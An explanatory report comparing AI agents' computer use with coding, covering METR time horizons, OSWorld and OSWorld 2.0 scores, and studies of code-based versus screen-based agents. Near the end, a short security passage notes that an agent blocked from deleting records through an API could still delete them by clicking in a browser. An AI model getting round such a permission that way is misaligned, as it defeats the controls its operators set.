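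In July 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, converted scores on nine benchmarks into human working time. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that the best models could handle software, maths contest and science tasks that take people 50 to 200 minutes or more. Their limit in computer use was 40 to 100 times shorter, or about two minutes.

### How METR estimated the gap

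METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length is based on how long a person takes, so a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

For most of its own software tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

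log(odds of success) = β × log₂(h / t)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero, the odds are even, and the agent succeeds half the time.

For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores from the public leaderboard, not results for individual tasks. It therefore used the β from its software tasks, about 0.6, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR took the human times from the OSWorld paper and lengthened them because people had failed more than a quarter of the tasks.

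A simplified version of the calculation gets close to METR's answer. The median task took people 112 seconds, and dividing by their success rate of 72.36 percent gives 155 seconds. In spring 2025, the top system on the leaderboard scored 42.5 percent, according to Epoch AI. With β at 0.6, that score puts its horizon about half a doubling below 155 seconds, or just under two minutes.

METR warned that results from any single benchmark were fairly noisy and that the trends depended heavily on the assumed task lengths. Some of those lengths were set informally. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the study, timed himself on maths problems and estimated programming times from his own interview practice. METR was especially unsure about OSWorld because it had to assume β. The true gap could easily have been 20-fold or 150-fold, but errors of that size wouldn't have eliminated it.

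METR estimated that computer use was roughly two years behind the other skills but improving about as fast.

### Was the problem seeing or acting?

Kwa had posted an early version of the results, *Cross-domain time horizon*, in which the time horizon for computer use was about 100 times shorter than for coding. He guessed that models were good at taking in a lot of information but bad at acting coherently. A reader replied that poor vision and clumsy use of the mouse were more likely causes.

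The original OSWorld experiments are good evidence for the reader's view. Xie and colleagues gave models the screen in different forms, including a screenshot and the accessibility tree, a text list of the buttons, boxes and other items on the screen, with their names and positions. GPT-4o completed 11.4 percent of tasks from the list and 5.0 percent from screenshots. Given both, it did no better than with the list alone. GPT-4 got the highest score, 12.2 percent, without seeing the screen. According to METR, more than three quarters of the failures Xie and colleagues sampled involved clicks in the wrong place.

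But even when GPT-4 was given the exact position of every button as text, it completed only one task in eight, while people completed 72 percent. Models also had a horizon about 50 times shorter on WebArena, a test of web tasks that METR treated as text-based, than on the software tests. Trouble interpreting images can't explain that, so Kwa seems to have been at least partly right too.

Models did reasonably well on some visual tests. On Video-MME, which asks questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4 percent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. In another test, GPT-4o's score fell only about 10 percent between the shortest and longest videos. METR decided that a time horizon made little sense here because video length barely predicted failure.

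A question about a long video may depend on only a few moments in it. Kwa thought a person could answer one question about a video of at least half an hour in about three minutes by searching the transcript. METR also checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of video length on a model's success. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the relevant parts of each video, and found no clear relationship between the length of those parts and the model's success.

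Models' multimodal skills were therefore at very different levels in 2025. A model could answer questions about an hour of video but fail to find a button in a still image. Google's Astra demonstration, in which the assistant remembered where a woman had left her glasses, relied mostly on video understanding, the stronger skill. It gave little evidence of whether the same model could book her a flight.

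### What OSWorld tests

OSWorld became the standard test of computer use, so most of the score history comes from it. It has 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux, using real programs such as Chrome, the GIMP image editor and the LibreOffice office suite. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building it. Each task starts with an instruction in ordinary English and a computer already set up for the task, for example with a half-finished spreadsheet open.

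When the agent stops, a script inspects the computer. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, for example, the script reads the browser's cookie file and checks that Amazon's are gone. The benchmark has 134 checking functions, because a spreadsheet, a photograph and a browser setting all need different checks. Thirty tasks are impossible, and the agent passes those by reporting that it can't do them.

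Most of the other tasks are short. The median task needs about six actions, such as clicks or text entries, according to Epoch AI's review of the benchmark. One task of that length is to fill the background layer of an open image with green. Only about 5 percent of tasks need more than 50 actions.

The human score of 72.36 percent comes from students with basic software skills who hadn't seen the tasks or the programs before. Some of the failures may have been caused by flaws in the benchmark. Epoch AI judged that about 10 percent of tasks had serious errors and that many others were ambiguous. For example, an instruction to align a text box to the right could mean moving the box or moving the words inside it. Two Epoch AI researchers disagreed about whether a reasonable person could tell which was meant.

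### Scores from 2024 to 2026

| Date | System | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model using screenshots alone | Original | 5.8% |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 using a text list of the screen | Original | 12.2% |
| Spring 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5 | Original | 42.5% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Verified | 47.3% |
| December 2025 | Best result Epoch AI recorded | Verified | 72.6% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Verified | 75.0% |
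| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 85.0% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, official leaderboard | Verified | 86.0% |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Verified | 90.2% |

The two GPT-5 figures are OpenAI's own, as reported by DevStyler. The June figure is from Anthropic's documentation, and R&D World (2026) compiled it alongside OpenAI's figure of 78.7 percent for GPT-5.5. The August figures are from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official leaderboard.

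In December 2025, reports that AI had reached the human level on OSWorld and that OpenAI's newest model was 25 points below that level could both have been correct. A leaderboard entry can be a single model or a larger system built around one or more models. Some systems use a second model to find buttons, and some make several attempts and choose the best. OpenAI's lower score is probably a better guide to what a ChatGPT user would have got that month.

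The step limit also affects scores. Xie and colleagues stopped their agents after 15 actions, but the leaderboard entry for Claude Fable 5 allowed 100. An agent with more steps has more chances to notice a missed click and try again, so some of the rise in scores since 2024 comes from the higher limit.

The test also kept changing. The Verified version changed most of the instructions and checking scripts, and by the time of Epoch AI's review, the OSWorld team had changed another 10 percent of the instructions. Fixing faulty tasks is sensible, but it can raise an agent's score even if the agent hasn't improved.

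With this much noise, small differences mean very little, but the rise from about 6 percent to 86 percent for models that work from screenshots is much too large to be noise.

### Scripts instead of clicks

A more serious objection, from Epoch AI, is that an agent can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface. By its count, typed commands alone are enough for about 15 percent of the tasks, including one that asks the agent to close a frozen program from the command line. In another 30 percent, short programs could replace much of the clicking. One task is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this with the mouse or a formula, but an agent can change the file with a few lines of Python, and the checking script tests only the result.

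An agent that was very good at code and poor at using a mouse could therefore score around 45 percent, which happened to be about the best score in mid-July 2025. That makes the score weak evidence that the leading agents could use a graphical interface, though it doesn't mean they relied entirely on scripts. Epoch AI found that agents with a tool for running code scored considerably higher than agents limited to the screen. It also found that Claude Sonnet 4, which had no such tool in that test, downloaded software for editing spreadsheets through Python.

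The objection is weaker for 2026. Yutori lists Claude Fable 5's 86 percent in a category for models with no accessibility tree and no separate channel for running code, so the model had to work from screenshots and act through the mouse and keyboard. It could presumably still type commands into a terminal window, as Sonnet 4 did. But if scripts can complete at most 45 percent of the tasks, a model that scores 86 percent must also be completing most of the rest.

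### Finding buttons and reading music

The ScreenSpot-Pro test measures perception more directly. A model sees a detailed screenshot of professional software and must locate one control, which may be a tiny icon among hundreds. The model doesn't have to plan or remember earlier steps. When researchers introduced the test in 2025, the best model they tried found 18.9 percent of the targets. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 92.7 percent for the model of that name, 76.9 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 87.3 percent for Claude Fable 5, all without extra tools.

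That is a large improvement in under two years, and strong evidence that inaccurate clicking is no longer the main problem. A 7 percent miss rate can still matter in a long task. An agent that had to hit 20 such targets in a row without correcting itself would succeed about a fifth of the time. In practice, though, it can look at the next screenshot and try again, and most buttons are easier to find than the ones in this test.

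Models' ability to read fine visual detail improved later and less evenly. OpenAI also tested how accurately its models could transcribe printed string quartet scores, on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in summer 2026, scored only 0.19, even though it could find most of the buttons in professional software. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84.

### The same questions by voice and by text

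Speech allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can ask a model the same question in writing and aloud. In December 2024 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis did this with Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 reasoning questions. GPT-4o answered 92 percent correctly in writing, but only 66 percent when it listened to the questions and spoke its answers.

The single model that handled sound directly did worse than a chain of separate models, like the one behind ChatGPT's first voice mode. The main problem seems to have been weaker reasoning about the words rather than mishearing them. One likely reason is that a spoken reply has to start almost immediately, leaving little time to work through the problem. Companies had also put much more effort into training models to reason in text.

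OpenAI's next major speech model, gpt-realtime, scored 82.8 percent in August 2025, so the gap on these questions shrank quickly. But the questions were fairly easy for text models even in 2024, and a harder set might show a wider gap. GPT-Live passes difficult questions to a text model, which suggests that OpenAI still found text models better at hard reasoning in July 2026.

### A harder version of OSWorld

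When scores on the original OSWorld test were near 85 percent, the OSWorld team at XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a much longer test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the original tasks.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim for a business trip. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to charges on a bank website and looks up an employee number in an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, so the agent should ask the user before submitting. A program simulates the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

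According to Epoch AI, the benchmark has two scores. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that an agent passes, with about 27 checkpoints per task. Under binary scoring, a task counts only if the agent passes every checkpoint. An agent that fills in a whole expense claim but attaches the wrong receipt would get a high partial score but zero under binary scoring.

In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8 percent but completed only 20.6 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 13 percent. On the original test, Opus 4.8 had scored above 83 percent.

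The reasons for failure had changed since 2024. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the agents could generally click and write code well enough, but they forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort recovering from mistakes. This seems to fit Kwa's explanation much better than his reader's. Vision was probably the larger problem in 2024, and once models could see the buttons, their trouble keeping track of a long job became easier to notice.

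Some visual weaknesses remained. When rebuilding a part from an engineering drawing, agents produced a plausible bracket with the wrong dimensions. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks that needed visual precision, but Opus was better at stopping to ask when necessary.

In September, OpenAI reported higher partial scores of 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results aren't directly comparable with June's 54.8 percent, because they come from a later version of the benchmark and cover only the tasks that work without internet access. A model scoring 72.6 percent could still leave a large share of the tasks unfinished, since in June a partial score above 50 percent went with a completion rate of about 20 percent.

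OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision and reports substantial progress on robotics tests. The September figures therefore probably understate what agents could do by December.

### How much of the gap has closed?

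Computer use has closed much of the gap with coding in percentage scores. In mid-July 2025, the best agents scored about 75 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 45 percent on OSWorld. A year later, the best agents on OSWorld-Verified had passed 85 percent, well above the human score.

Measured by time horizon, though, multimodal skills still appear to lag far behind coding. By the simplified calculation used earlier, a score of 86 percent on OSWorld-Verified implies a horizon of about 21 minutes, more than ten times the figure for spring 2025. But coding agents were improving too. If their horizon had kept doubling every four months from about 100 minutes in March 2025, it would have passed 30 hours by August 2026. METR can't confirm that because its tasks aren't long enough, and since May 2026 it has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even a 16-hour coding horizon would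 be about 45 times as long as the 21 minutes implied by the OSWorld-Verified score.

Coding agents can complete longer tasks than agents that use a screen, and the ratio between those lengths may have barely changed since METR's study, when it was between 40 and 100. Scores on OSWorld and coding tests converged partly because neither can go above 100 percent. Agents that use a screen got much better at two-minute tasks while coding agents moved on to tasks that take a day.

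The 21-minute estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from a test made up mostly of two-minute tasks, and METR warns that its method can produce large errors far from a benchmark's typical task length. Faulty tasks may hold down the top scores, which would make the real figure higher. The *OSWorld 2.0* results suggest it could be lower, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20 to 24 percent of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes.

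Task length also only partly predicts how hard computer use is for agents. Completion rates on *OSWorld 2.0* fell to zero on the longest tasks, but of the tasks that people could do in under half an hour, only 11 percent were easy for agents and 44 percent were hard. A person can close a moving pop-up in a second or two, while an agent may never manage it. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that trends in software time horizons carry over only partly to computer use.

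Developers design new tests to be difficult, so a low score on one isn't by itself evidence of a lag. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored only 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a hard test of command-line work. The kinds of tasks that agents fail are better evidence of a continuing lag, and they often include tasks an office worker would find routine.

### Speed, cost and interruptions

Scores also leave out several things that would affect whether anyone uses an agent, including reliability. A time horizon is the length of task an agent completes half the time, and few people would trust their expenses to an agent that fails that often. In its 2025 discussion of METR's work, Epoch AI noted that the software horizon fell from an hour to about 15 minutes if the agent had to succeed 80 percent of the time. A similar reduction would have cut the two-minute horizon for computer use to about 30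 seconds, and a task that short is hardly worth typing a request for.

OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes to do a typical *OSWorld 2.0* task, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A person takes longer, at 1.6 hours, but would normally finish the task, whereas someone may need to find and correct the agent's mistakes.

Cost was a bigger obstacle in June. Claude Opus 4.8 used about $72 of computing per task at its most thorough setting and completed only a fifth of the tasks, so each finished task cost about $350. A person paid $50 an hour would cost about $80 for the median task. GPT-5.5 was cheaper, at about $26 per attempt and just under $200 per finished task. Prices fall quickly in this field, but scores reported without costs can make an agent look much closer to practical use than it is.

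The original OSWorld has almost no interruptions. The screen mostly stays the same while the agent thinks, whereas real screens change. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, a promotional pop-up drifts around a travel website, so its close button has moved by the time the agent finds it in a screenshot and works out where to click. In another, a colleague's message overrides a purchasing rule while the agent is reading a different request, and a later message changes the budget. Even OSWorld 2.0 has only six tasks with a moving screen and ten in which new information arrives partway through.

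Both versions also rely heavily on well-known programs that models have read a great deal about. Many office workers spend their day in specialised software that has few public manuals and follows their own company's rules. A good score in LibreOffice is weak evidence of how well a model would handle that software. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) names such software as the next goal, and describes a project with a contract-management company to turn the kind of work its customers do into training tasks and tests.

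## Why is writing code easier for a model than clicking on a screen?

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether phone agents need the screen at all, compares two ways of deleting a video from an Android phone. An agent that taps the screen takes seven steps, because it has to open the Files app, get through a menu to the right folder, search for the video and confirm. An agent that types commands takes three steps, since it can list the folder, delete the file and list the folder again to check.

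Code had another advantage in 2024 because models were bad at finding buttons in screenshots. That advantage has mostly gone, but code still lets a model do far more with each action and often makes errors easier to notice.

### What the model receives and what it can do

| | Code or commands | API call | Screen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Exact text | Text with named fields | A picture of whatever is visible |
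| What one action can do | Run a loop over a thousand files | One operation that the service offers | One click, or typing into one box |
| What an error usually looks like | A message | A message or an error code | An unchanged or unexpected screen |
| Undoing a mistake | Easy with saved versions, otherwise often impossible | Only if the service allows it | The app's undo button, if it has one |
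| What it can reach | Files, and programs that accept commands | Services that have an API and grant access | Almost anything a person can operate |

If a folder contains 200 files, a command returns all 200 names, spelled exactly. A screenshot shows only the part of the list that fits in the window. The model has to read the names from the picture, work out the coordinates of the one it wants, and scroll to see the rest. The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click.

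A click does one thing, and the model usually has to look at the screen again before choosing the next. A program can repeat an operation, save a result for later, or do different things depending on what it finds. An API call is as exact as a command but usually performs a single operation. According to Zhu and Cai, it is also the easiest kind of action to control, because the service can check who is calling, reject a badly formed request and keep a record.

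Failed code usually produces an error message describing the problem, often with a line number. A missed click may leave the screen unchanged, so the agent has to notice that nothing happened. Commands can also fail without an error message. *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026), a project that builds command-line tools for graphical programs, often ran into programs that reported success without producing a usable file, so its tools check the file itself.

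Whether mistakes are easier to undo in code than on a screen depends on the user's setup. Programmers keep their work under version control, which stores earlier versions, so they can see exactly what an agent changed and reverse it. Most people's documents folders have nothing like that. Files deleted from the command line usually skip the trash, where files deleted by clicking usually go. A wrong command inside a loop can also ruin a thousand files before anyone looks.

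### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent has to total 40 receipts, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. The figures are illustrative.

An agent working through the screen might need 150 actions for the job, or nearly four per receipt, to open each file, select a cell, type the amount and so on. If each action works 99 percent of the time, the chance that all 150 work is 0.99^150, or about 22 percent. A coding agent might need six steps, including listing the files, writing a script, running it and checking the count. Each of these steps is harder than a click, so assume that it works only 97 percent of the time. The chance that all six work is then 0.97^6, or about 83 percent. To match that, each of the screen agent's actions would have to work 99.88 percent of the time.

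If the agent detects every error and tries again once, a step fails only when both attempts fail. This happens once in 10,000 screen actions (0.01 × 0.01) and nine times in 10,000 code steps (0.03 × 0.03). The success rate rises to 98.5 percent for the screen agent and 99.5 percent for the coding agent, so the gap almost disappears. Detecting errors therefore matters as much as the number of steps. In this example, a screen agent that detected every error would do better than a coding agent that detected none.

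| What happens after an error | 150 screen actions | 6 code steps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never notices | 22% | 83% |
| It notices half the time and retries once | 47% | 91% |
| It always notices, but recovers only 57% of the time | 53% | 93% |
| It always notices and retries once, with the usual odds | 98.5% | 99.5% |

The third row is there because real errors are not independent. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports that its coding agent's attempts to edit a file had a 90.5 percent chance of eventually succeeding at the outset, but only a 57.2 percent chance after one failed edit. An agent that has misunderstood a file once will probably misunderstand it again, and an error message doesn't always help.

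Code can also repeat a mistake. A script that mixes up the day and the month will do so on every receipt from the same shop, while a mistyped amount affects only one receipt.

Some evidence suggests that longer tasks fail more often in practice. In tests of CoAct-1, a 2025 system that could both write code and click, the share of failures rose with the number of steps. Compounding errors probably explain only part of this pattern, because difficult tasks need more steps and agents that are stuck tend to keep going. SWE-agent's successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while its unsuccessful ones averaged 21.

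### Early tests of code as a way of acting

In early 2024 most agents acted by writing one tool call at a time, either as text in an agreed format or as JSON, a notation for data with named fields. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, in which models write Python instead. The models had the same tools in every format, but a Python program could call several in a loop and pass the result of one to the next.

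The researchers tested 17 models on 82 tasks, such as planning a trip or working through financial data, with up to ten turns per task. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4 percent of the tasks with Python, 53.7 percent with text and 52.4 percent with JSON. The paper's claim of an improvement of up to 20 percent comes from this 20.7-point lead over text. The model also needed about two fewer turns per task with Python.

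Python was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models. This is weaker evidence than GPT-4's result, because many of the open models solved almost nothing in any format.

On tasks that needed only one tool call, the same version of GPT-4 got 82.7 percent right with JSON and 76.7 percent with Python. Its large gain with Python on the longer tasks therefore seems to have come from combining calls, not from Python being easier to write.

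Coding agents needed more than access to a command line. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 software issues and an ordinary Linux shell, the standard program for typing commands, and it fixed 11 percent of them. With SWE-agent's own commands added, the same model fixed 18 percent. A shell works in text, but it was designed for people. Changing several lines in the middle of a file is awkward, and many commands print nothing when they succeed, which can confuse a model. SWE-agent instead returned a sentence saying that the command had worked.

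The researchers then removed or changed one feature at a time:

- Without the special editing command, which replaced a range of lines and showed the result, the score fell from 18 to 10.3 percent.
- The editing command also rejected changes that broke the code's syntax. Removing only this check lowered the score to 15 percent.
- Showing search results one by one, as code editors do for people, gave 12 percent. This was worse than having no search command at all (15.7 percent), because the model tended to go through every match.
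- Showing 100 lines of a file at once worked better than showing 30 lines or the whole file.

A difference of three percentage points is only nine issues out of 300, so some of the smaller effects may be noise. The loss from removing the editing command is less likely to be noise.

Stronger models seem to need less of this help. When Gu and colleagues gave phone agents some general-purpose tools in addition to raw commands, weaker models improved substantially, but stronger ones did not consistently improve. Some of the work of adapting the command line for models was therefore temporary, which fits with the Claude Code team's decision to add as little as possible around the model.

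### Adding a programmer to a screen agent

*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an orchestrator divides up the task and assigns each piece either to a programmer, which writes and runs scripts, or to an operator, which looks at the screen and clicks. The researchers tested the full system on OSWorld, then with only one of the two workers.

| | Code only | Screen only | Both |
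|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.7% | 50.7% | 60.8% |
| Office programs | 40.9% | 43.5% | 64.8% |
| Browser, email and video player | 16.2% | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| Average steps | 1.14 | 11.20 | 10.15 |

Code alone had the lowest score, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that scripts could handle at most about 45 percent of OSWorld. But when code worked, it took very few steps, and in office programs, combining code with clicking solved far more tasks than either did alone.

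Song and colleagues emphasise that CoAct-1 needed about 10 steps per solved task, while a leading screen agent needed 15. But their own screen operator needed only 11.2, so adding the programmer saved about one step on average. This comparison is a little unfair to the full system, which also solved harder tasks. Still, the clearest benefit of adding the programmer was that the system solved more tasks.

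The results also depend on the models. The programmer used o4-mini, a fairly small model, and the operator used one that OpenAI had trained specifically to control computers. A stronger programmer might have narrowed the gap between the first two columns, but it still couldn't have used buttons that had no equivalent command.

### Giving graphical programs a command line

*CLI-Anything* tries to remove that limit by building commands for programs that people normally operate with a mouse. The builder first finds out how a program stores its work and whether it can run scripts, then writes a set of commands on top of the program.

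Blender, a 3D graphics program, was a good candidate because it already accepts Python scripts. With the new tool, an agent can type commands to add a cube, give it a metal surface and place a light. The tool records the scene in a text file that the agent can inspect, and keeps earlier versions so the agent can undo a change. It then turns the file into a script, which Blender runs to produce the image.

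The card game Slay the Spire II had no such scripting, so the developers had to put a small component inside the running game to read the cards and enemies and to accept 24 kinds of action, such as playing a card. The approach can therefore work even for programs without built-in scripting, but it can take a lot of work for a single program.

The June 2026 paper lists 65 of these tools and 18 made by others. It reports how often agents use them but not how often they complete a task.

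*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared screen agents with command-line agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. Both got the same instructions and starting files, and the same scripts checked their results. The best screen agent, using GPT-5.4, completed 59.1 percent of the tasks. The best command-line agent, using the newer GPT-5.5 and CLI-Anything's tools, completed 48.2 percent.

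The difference was larger when the same model used both methods. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 55.9 percent through the screen and 24.3 percent through commands. GPT-5.4 also completed only 24.3 percent of the tasks through commands.

Most of the failures came from the tools, whose original commands could satisfy only 37.6 percent of the individual checks the tasks required. After the researchers added missing commands, the success rate with GPT-5.5 rose to 69.3 percent, 10 points above the best screen agent. They treat this as an upper limit, not a fair result for the published tools, because they had used the checking scripts to identify what was missing.

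| Kind of task | Screen, GPT-5.4 | Original commands, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 88.2% | 35.3% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% |
| 3D design | 46.9% | 67.3% |
| Building games | 84.2% | 100% |

Commands did best where the result was a well-structured file. They even led slightly in visual design, because many of those tasks involved diagrams. A diagram file lists shapes, labels and connecting lines, and an agent can set these directly instead of dragging them into place.

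This experiment has an important limit as evidence about coding agents. To isolate the effect of the interface, the researchers barred the command-line agents from editing files directly or writing their own programs to do the work. When a command was missing, the agents couldn't write a substitute the way a coding agent normally would. This made them more like the banking agent with its four fixed tools than like Claude Code.

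*OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two methods on 343 tasks suited to both and allowed more freedom, including scripts and direct changes to files. The screen agents still completed more tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 75.2 percent through the screen, averaging 288 seconds per task, while Claude Code completed fewer but averaged 141 seconds. *GUI vs. CLI* adapted its tasks from OpenComputer, so the two results aren't fully independent, but they suggest that code was not the more reliable way to operate ordinary desktop software in spring 2026. Code was faster, however, and had an advantage where the work consisted of files.

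Commands did better in tests on phones. Gu and colleagues connected coding agents to Android through a developer tool that accepts typed commands, and gave them no screenshots. On one standard benchmark, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 71.8 percent of the tasks, compared with 69.3 percent for the best screen agent the researchers could run themselves. On a harder benchmark, the scores were 51.9 and 43.2 percent. The screen agents used much smaller models, so some of Claude Code's lead probably came from its larger model.

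The gap was wider on 45 new kinds of task that the researchers chose because they are hard to do through a screen. Some involved changing many items at once, and others required combining information from several apps, such as "did anyone text me during my meetings yesterday?" Command-line agents completed 61 to 69 percent of the tasks, while screen agents completed 22 to 33 percent. This selection favours commands, but people might plausibly ask an assistant to do these tasks, and benchmarks built around tapping would leave them out.

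### What the screen can do that code can't

The main argument for using the screen is that it gives an agent access to more software. Many programs have no API, or have one that covers only some of their functions. A screen agent can use these programs without anyone first building a connection. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) cites an estimate that 60 to 80 percent of business workflows are accessible only through graphical interfaces. The estimate comes from a 2018 article, so it is a poor guide to what coding agents can reach now, but the share is unlikely to be small.

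The screen also shows information that a command may leave out. A greyed-out button shows that a form is incomplete, and a red warning may explain why. Someone checking a slide needs to see whether the text runs off the edge. Graphical programs also fill in details automatically, such as the name of a new object. In *GUI vs. CLI*, agents using commands often had to guess these details, and a wrong guess could make an otherwise correct file fail.

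Some tasks are inherently visual. Gu and colleagues worked out command-line solutions for 103 of the 116 tasks in the first phone benchmark. The other 13 included copying information from photographs of receipts, drawing freehand and taking a picture. The agents in this test worked only from text, so they couldn't see the photographs.

Newer models also seem to lose much less performance when they work through a screen. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested the same Gemini models on four kinds of task, including finding a route through a simulated building and marking objects in a video. The agent performed the same operations through buttons and menus in one condition and through API calls in the other.

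| Task | API | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions through a building | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Finding a place by talking to a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Marking parts of a 3D scene | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Marking objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The scores differ by at most four points out of 100. In 2024, by contrast, GPT-4o completed more than twice as many OSWorld tasks when given a text list of what was on the screen as when given screenshots.

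This test favours the screen, because the researchers built the software for agents and gave both versions the same operations. An ordinary spreadsheet program doesn't have a button for every short script someone might write. The result suggests that the handicap is now having to work through whatever buttons the program provides, usually one at a time, much more than looking and clicking in themselves.

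Long tasks make using a screen harder still. *MCPWorld* (2025) compared agents that used the screen, agents that used ready-made tool calls, and agents that could use either. The screen agents could reach more, and they succeeded on 70.7 percent of tasks overall, compared with 53.2 percent for agents using tool calls and 75.1 percent for agents with both. But as tasks became more complex, success fell by 55 percent for the screen agents and by only 23 percent for those using tool calls, so the screen's advantage shrank.

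### Programs that also click

Screen agents could already partly make up for slow clicking by outputting several clicks at once. But the model has to choose all of them before it sees the result of the first. If an unexpected window opens after the second click, the remaining clicks may land in the wrong place. An agent can also use different methods for different parts of a task.

A program can check its results as it runs. It can click a button, wait for a file to appear, read the file and click the next button only if the contents are right. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a harness around this idea at Alibaba, in which the model writes Python that can combine mouse clicks, shell commands and calculations in one program. Their paper, *OpenGCUA*, describes a list of clicks as "a program without control flow", meaning it has no loops or conditions.

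In one example, GPT-6 Astra had to send an email reply. Its program copied the draft out of the mail window, compared it with a saved version and clicked Send only if the two matched. In another, it had to inspect a 3D object. The program did the repetitive work of collecting 25 views, cropping them and arranging them in a single image, but the model still had to judge what the image showed.

The researchers tested eight models on 82 tasks from OSWorld 2.0. The baseline agents used only the screen but could send several clicks at once. With the full system, the average partial score rose from 45.3 to 64.9, and the number of steps fell by 53 percent. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 67.1 to 75.7, and its steps per task fell from 102 to 34. The model fully completed 46.3 percent of the tasks, up from 36.6 percent.

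For three models, the researchers also added the features separately.

| Partial score | Clicks only | Clicks and shell commands | Programs that combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 57.2 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.9 | 56.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 55.8 | 63.2 |

Most of the benefit came from giving a screen agent shell commands, which added about 20 points on average. Letting the model combine everything in programs added another 6, but this smaller gain is less certain because these are selected runs. Stronger models had less to gain. Claude Opus 5 scored 60.7 with clicks, 65.7 with shell commands, and 70.1 with the full system.

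The weakest screen agents improved most, which suggests that code can make up for poor skill with a mouse. It can't make up for it completely, because a program that sees only screenshots can't easily check whether a button is enabled or what a text box contains. The version of OpenGCUA for real computers therefore also uses the accessibility tree, a text list of the items on the screen. It can often press a button through that list without moving the mouse pointer, so the user can keep working.

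OpenAI has moved in the same direction. *OpenGCUA* reports that OpenAI's developer guide used to rely mainly on a tool for mouse and keyboard actions. With GPT-6 Astra, the guide began recommending that models write short programs to control the computer. Computer use, the main rival to coding agents in 2025, was becoming partly a coding task.

Letting an agent use both structured calls and the screen also creates a security problem. A company might block its agent from deleting records through an API, but the agent could still open the same records in a browser and click Delete. Zhu and Cai recommend that agents use structured calls where these are adequate and the screen otherwise, with the same permissions and record-keeping for both.

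## Why did training improve coding first?

A command line is only useful to a model that knows which commands to type. Companies train models in two main stages, and code had an advantage in both. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text from a huge collection of documents. In later training, it practises tasks and receives rewards for completing them. Much of code's advantage in this later stage came from how easily companies could run and check the practice tasks. Screen agents improved quickly once researchers built similar tasks for desktop software.

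### Code came with explanations

Models learn to program partly from GitHub and from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Both sites include discussions of problems as well as code. For example, someone might report in plain English that a calendar app shows the wrong day in Tokyo. Programmers work out the cause in the discussion below the report. A commit then records which lines a programmer changed, and a new test confirms that the date is right.

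All of this is text that connects what somebody wanted with what they did and how they knew it worked. Programmers wrote it for each other, so AI companies got it almost for free. The 128,018 public projects that *Agentic Much?* searched are a small fraction of what GitHub hosts.

Office work leaves much less of a record than coding does. When an accountant reconciles a bank statement, the spreadsheet may survive, but usually nobody records the clicks, and the accountant has no reason to write down the purpose of each one.

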